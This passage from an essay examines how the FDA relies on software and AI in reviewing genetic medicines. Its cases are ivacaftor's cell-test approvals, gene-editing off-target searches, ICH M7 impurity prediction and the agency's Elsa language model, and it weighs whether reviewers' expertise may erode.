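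The law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug works. Companies have traditionally supplied two trials, though one trial with good supporting evidence can be enough. Both of the FDA's review centers apply this standard, including the biologics center, which reviews gene therapies.

### When there are too few patients for a trial

Treatments for rare genetic variants fit this system badly. Suppose a treatment improves patients' scores on some measure by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. A trial that compares two equal groups needs about 64 patients in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If only 20 people in the country have the variant and all of them join, the chance falls to less than one in five. To bring it back to 80%, the effect would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations. The FDA must therefore turn away most such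 treatments or give more weight to other evidence, such as gene sequences, tests on cells and computer models.

In 2017 the FDA accepted tests on cells as evidence for the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor. People with cystic fibrosis inherit faults in a gene for a channel that lets chloride out of cells, and thick mucus builds up in their lungs. Ivacaftor helps the channel stay open. Researchers have recorded about 2,000 variants of the gene, many of them in only a few patients. By 2014 the FDA had approved the drug for ten variants, based on clinical trials.

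The manufacturer, Vertex, then put other variants into rat cells, one at a time, and measured the flow of chloride with and without the drug. A variant qualified if ivacaftor raised the flow by at least 10% of the normal level, for example from 5% of normal to 15%. In May 2017 the FDA used these results to extend the approval from 10 variants to 33, without a new trial for each. The decision covered about 900 more patients.

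The FDA had reason to trust the test, because its results broadly agreed with the trials for variants that had been through both. A variant called G970R was an exception. Cells with it responded to ivacaftor, but the few trial patients who had it hardly did. Researchers later found that the laboratory had given the cells a copy of the gene without the stretches that human cells normally cut out. G970R mainly disrupts this cutting, so the test could not reproduce the fault. The FDA left G970R off its list because it had results from patients, which it will often lack for rarer variants. A program trained on the cell tests alone would have wrongly predicted that patients with G970R would respond to the drug.

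The ivacaftor case therefore supports only part of Cuéllar's forecast. The evidence came from the laboratory instead of the clinic, and a program might one day predict such laboratory results, but people designed the test, set the 10% threshold and decided what the results meant.

### Gene editing for a single patient

Gene editing is the extreme case of this problem, because a treatment may suit only one person. In early 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor they had designed for his mutation, which kept his liver from clearing ammonia. The FDA cleared the treatment plan in a week, according to OTS's *FDAs Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026).

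A year later the FDA proposed a general approach in *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It covers gene editing and RNA-based treatments for conditions so rare that a randomised trial usually "is not feasible". A developer identifies the genetic fault that causes the disease and aims the treatment at it. The developer must also know how the disease progresses without treatment (its natural history), confirm that the treatment made the intended change, and show that patients improved. Knowledge of the natural history largely takes the place of a control group, so the standard it must meet matters a good deal. SCGE (2026), a gene-editing research consortium, complained that the FDA's requirement of a "well-characterized" natural history was vague.

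The legal standard for approval stays the same. However, the law firm McDermott's note *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* points out that the first study in people may have to serve as the main evidence for approval. Reviewers will have data from fewer patients and will depend more on the biological argument.

On October 27, 2026, the FDA went further and proposed letting a single licence cover many versions of a gene-editing treatment. These might differ, for example, in the guide RNA, the short molecule that leads the editor to its place in the DNA. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* explains that a developer would define in advance which parts could vary and by how much. The FDA would then treat a new version within those limits as a manufacturing change. Existing clinical evidence and laboratory tests could support it without another trial, though the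 developer would still have to test each version for unintended edits.

The FDA has so far kept the approach since the departure of Marty Makary, the commissioner who promoted it. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) presents the October proposal as building on the agency's earlier moves. But the February document was still a non-binding draft in June, and the October one is a draft whose comment period closed only on November 27. Another change of acting commissioner in December makes the timetable harder to predict. The February draft drew 154 comments, according to RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program*, and several groups wanted the FDA to include diseases that are less rare. If the FDA agreed, many more approvals would depend on this kind of evidence.

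### Searching the genome for wrong turnings

A genome editor sometimes changes DNA in the wrong place, usually where the sequence resembles its target. Nobody can search three billion letters by eye for such places, so programs have done this from the start. FDA's *Safety Assessment of Genome Editing in Human Gene Therapy Products* (2026), which draws on earlier advice, describes how developers should combine programs with experiments. Computer searches and laboratory tests both identify suspect sites. The developer then edits suitable cells and sequences them to see whether the editor changed those sites. Programs also search databases of human genetic variation, because each person's DNA differs from the standard genome in several million places, and one of those differences might create a new match for the editor.

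The result of a search depends on its settings. Take a guide that matches 20 letters of DNA, for an editor that also needs a particular short marker beside the target. If the genome were a random string, the expected number of sites with at most *k* mismatched letters would be

(6.2 billion ÷ 16) × Σ C(20, *i*) × 3^*i* ÷ 4^20, summing over *i* from 0 to *k*

The 6.2 billion figure includes starting points on both strands, and about one in 16 has the marker. A search that allows three mismatches would find about 11 sites, while allowing four would find 150 and allowing five nearly 1,500. Real genomes contain many repeats, so the true numbers differ from guide to guide, but they rise just as steeply. If the developer sets the limit too low, the laboratory may never test a dangerous site, and if the limit is too high, the search will find more sites than anyone can test.

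The FDA therefore asks developers to justify their settings and to include alternative markers that an editor is known to accept. A reviewer who understands how editors recognise DNA can dispute these choices, even though no person could do the search unaided. The FDA can supervise the search program mainly because sequencing the edited cells gives it an independent check.

### The programs that replaced a laboratory test

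The clearest case of programs replacing part of a drug's safety testing predates Cuéllar's essay. In 2014 regulators and drug companies from several parts of the world agreed ICH M7, a guideline on impurities, which are traces of other chemicals that manufacturing leaves in a medicine. Some impurities damage DNA, and the usual laboratory check for this is the Ames test, which uses bacteria that cannot make a nutrient they need. Certain mutations restore this ability, so researchers expose the bacteria to the chemical and count the colonies that grow without the nutrient.

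If a company has no such results for an impurity, M7 lets it use two prediction programs instead. One must be an expert system in the strict sense, applying rules that chemists have written about which molecular structures tend to cause mutations. The other must be statistical, with weights learned from past test results. If neither finds a worrying structure, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic and skip laboratory testing. If either does, the company can run the Ames test or keep the amount of the impurity very low. For a medicine that people take for many years, the limit is generally 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical risk of one extra cancer in 100,000 people.

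Experts can still overrule the programs in either direction, as long as they explain why. For example, the statistical program may flag an impurity because it contains a fragment found in several known mutagens. A chemist who looks up those mutagens may find that their mutagenicity comes from another part of the molecule, which the impurity lacks. A chemist may also recognise a reactive group that neither program covers.

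Dobo and colleagues (2012) measured the difference expert review makes in *In silico methods combined with expert knowledge rule out mutagenic potential of pharmaceutical impurities*, a survey of eight drug companies. Of the chemicals that programs alone cleared, 6% were mutagenic in the laboratory test. When experts also reviewed the predictions, that fell to 1%. Using several programs instead of one made little difference. The companies were reporting on their own chemicals, and the programs have improved since, so the gap may now be smaller. Still, the survey is direct evidence that experts with a program did better than the program alone, which hurricane forecasters can no longer show for storm tracks.

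Experts are also needed before the programs run, to work out which chemicals to check. In 2018 companies recalled batches of valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine, that contained a probable carcinogen called NDMA. Toxicologists had known for decades that NDMA was dangerous, and a program would have flagged it at once. But a manufacturer had changed its process, and nobody had realised that the new process could produce NDMA, so nobody had run a program to check for it.

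Laboratories have kept their skill in the Ames test under M7, because companies still run it on new drugs and on impurities that the programs flag. These tests also give the programs' developers new results to learn from. Regulators could therefore return to the test more easily than most agencies could return to a task they had automated. If regulators lost confidence in the programs, they could ask for the test again, and companies could order it from laboratories that already perform it.

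### What the FDA's own AI does

M7's programs mostly run on companies' computers, although toxicologists at the FDA's drug center can make their own predictions to check a company's. In June 2025 the agency introduced Elsa, a large language model for its own staff. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Elsa helps to write and summarise reports, and the FDA has also described using it to compare drug labels and write code. In December 2025 the agency announced "agentic" tools to support reviews, inspections and office work. These tools carry out several steps of a task without a new instruction for each. Bilodeau cites a Bipartisan Policy Center study which found that the number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025.

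Version 4.0 of Elsa arrived in spring 2026. The FDA also moved its application and submission systems onto a new platform, HALO, which gives reviewers more ways to use generative AI, according to a Taiwanese news report (康, 2026, *美國FDA設首位科技與AI副專員 Jared Seehafer引領監管創新*). Since November 16, 2026, the agency has called AI "super intelligence", as an executive order requires (FDA, 2026).

In July 2025 employees told CNN that the first version of Elsa had cited studies that did not exist and misrepresented real ones. Some found it useful for meeting notes and summaries, but said they had to check anything important. Those accounts are more than a year old, and language models have improved a great deal since, so Elsa 4.0 may well be much more reliable.

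Even a reliable assistant is hard to check quickly. If a summary of an application contains 200 factual statements and two are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has only a 19% chance of finding at least one mistake. To be sure of finding both, the reviewer would have to check nearly everything, and then the summary saves little time. Reviewers can do better by checking the statements that matter most to the decision, but only if they know which those are.

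It has not always been clear who is in charge of this work. Jeremy Walsh, the chief AI officer, and Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, both left in 2026. In July Tala Fakhouri, who used to work on AI policy at the FDA, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who led agency-wide efforts and how they were governed. In September the health department made Jared Seehafer the FDA's first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, and appointed permanent heads of the two centers that review medicines, Reuters reported. Seehafer had advised the agency for a year and had run a start-up that sold software for complying with FDA rules.

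Having a named leader partly addresses Cuéllar's worry that automation would spread responsibility between officials and the people who build their software. Seehafer can answer for the agency's strategy, but not for what a reviewer did with a particular summary. Under a proposal in a guest column in the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026), the FDA would keep Elsa's output on file when it influences the agency's letters to a company, along with the human reasons for adopting it. These records would also help the FDA, since a supervisor could see how often reviewers changed Elsa's output.

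### Which review tasks programs could take over

The FDA's work divides unevenly into tasks where programs help, tasks where they already substitute for something else, and tasks where they could do either. The table's second column describes the situation in late 2026. The other three columns are judgments that nobody has yet tested at the FDA.

| Task | Program's role | Could the skill fade? | Could the FDA catch mistakes? | Cost of going back |
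|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising applications | Assists | Yes, especially among recruits | Yes, if staff have time to check | Low while veterans remain |
| Recalculating trial results | Assists | Little, while statisticians choose the methods | Yes, with a different analysis | Low |
| Weighing benefits and harms | Assists slightly | Little so far | Partly, since some of it is a value judgment | High |
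| Testing impurities for mutations | Replaces the test when two programs clear an impurity | Little, since laboratories still run the test | Yes, with the Ames test | Low |
| Searching the genome for similar sites | Does work that people never could | There was no manual skill to lose | Partly, by sequencing edited cells | No manual method exists |
| Predicting liver damage | Could go either way | Yes | Slowly, after the drug is on sale | High |
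| Judging new versions of a gene editor | Could go either way | Yes | Poorly, because patients are few | High |

New reviewers learn what an application normally looks like partly by working through applications and summarising them, so having a program write the summaries could weaken their training even though they still make the decisions. If the FDA refills its lost posts, many of its reviewers will have started their careers with Elsa, much as Amy started hers with the Finnish firm's program. The agency could reasonably ask recruits to write their first few summaries without Elsa, and after that to use it more for explanations than for finished text.

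Weighing benefits against harms is hard to hand over to a program for a different reason. Suppose a cancer drug gives patients three more months of life on average but causes liver failure in one patient in 200. A program can estimate both figures, but it cannot recommend approval without a rule for how much extra life justifies that risk. Cuéllar warned in The Regulatory Review that an expert system could make such tradeoffs implicitly without addressing them. A reviewer who accepted the recommendation might not notice that someone had chosen the rule.

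Liver damage is a good candidate for prediction because trials often miss it. If a drug severely damages the liver of one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial giving it to 3,000 people will have no cases. The FDA is reviewing an AI tool that predicts this kind of harm, according to Shroff (2026), in *AI Roundup*. The tool will make the work of toxicologists and doctors more valuable if they use it to decide where to look harder, but it will replace some of that work if companies and reviewers come to treat a low predicted risk as a reason not to look. The agency would eventually learn of serious mistakes from reports about patients, but perhaps only after hundreds of thousands of people had taken the drug.

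Cuéllar's fear seems most realistic for the review of new versions of a gene editor. At present a specialist has to judge whether a version stays within the agreed limits and whether its laboratory results are good enough. If the FDA eventually licensed 40 such products and each gained 25 versions a year, it would face 1,000 similar decisions a year, each with files in much the same form. Such decisions would be close to ideal for a computer program, and an agency short of staff would have a strong reason to use one.

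Patients' results would be a poor guide to whether that program was right. If a version treats five people and an unintended edit gives each of them a 2% chance of cancer, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them will develop it. The FDA could pool results from 100 versions, covering 500 patients, and would expect about ten cases if every version carried that risk. But pooling would hide a fault in a single version. The agency would have to depend on laboratory checks, and on people who could tell when those checks were unsuitable, as the cell test was for G970R.

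### The forecast so far

Cuéllar was right that programs would do more of the analysis behind specialised drugs, and that genetic medicine would encourage this. FDA officials told a conference in June 2026 that more company submissions were using AI together with data from ordinary medical care, as RAPS's *DIA* reported. The shortage of patients has probably contributed to this growth as much as progress in sequencing has, because when a trial has too few patients, researchers have to infer more of a treatment's effects from cells and sequences.

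He was partly right about substitution. Two years before he wrote, M7 allowed programs to replace a test, but it was a laboratory test, and toxicologists still had to question the result. There is no comparable evidence that a program has replaced a whole group of the FDA's specialists. The agency's recent staff losses had other causes, and nobody has measured whether Elsa is making the remaining reviewers less able to work without it. His prediction that expertise would erode is still conjecture in the field he chose as his example.

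How hard it would be to rebuild the FDA's expertise would depend on which kind it lost. Universities and companies train gene-editing scientists whatever the FDA does, so it could hire people who understand the technology. But those recruits would not have read many rival companies' applications, including the failed ones, as long-serving FDA reviewers have. Much of that material is confidential, so a company's toxicologist mostly knows that company's own failures. Elsa or its successors might make the written records easier to search. But if recruits ask the program instead of the colleague who remembers the last similar case, the FDA could lose the knowledge that was never written down without noticing, and it could not hire outsiders who have it.
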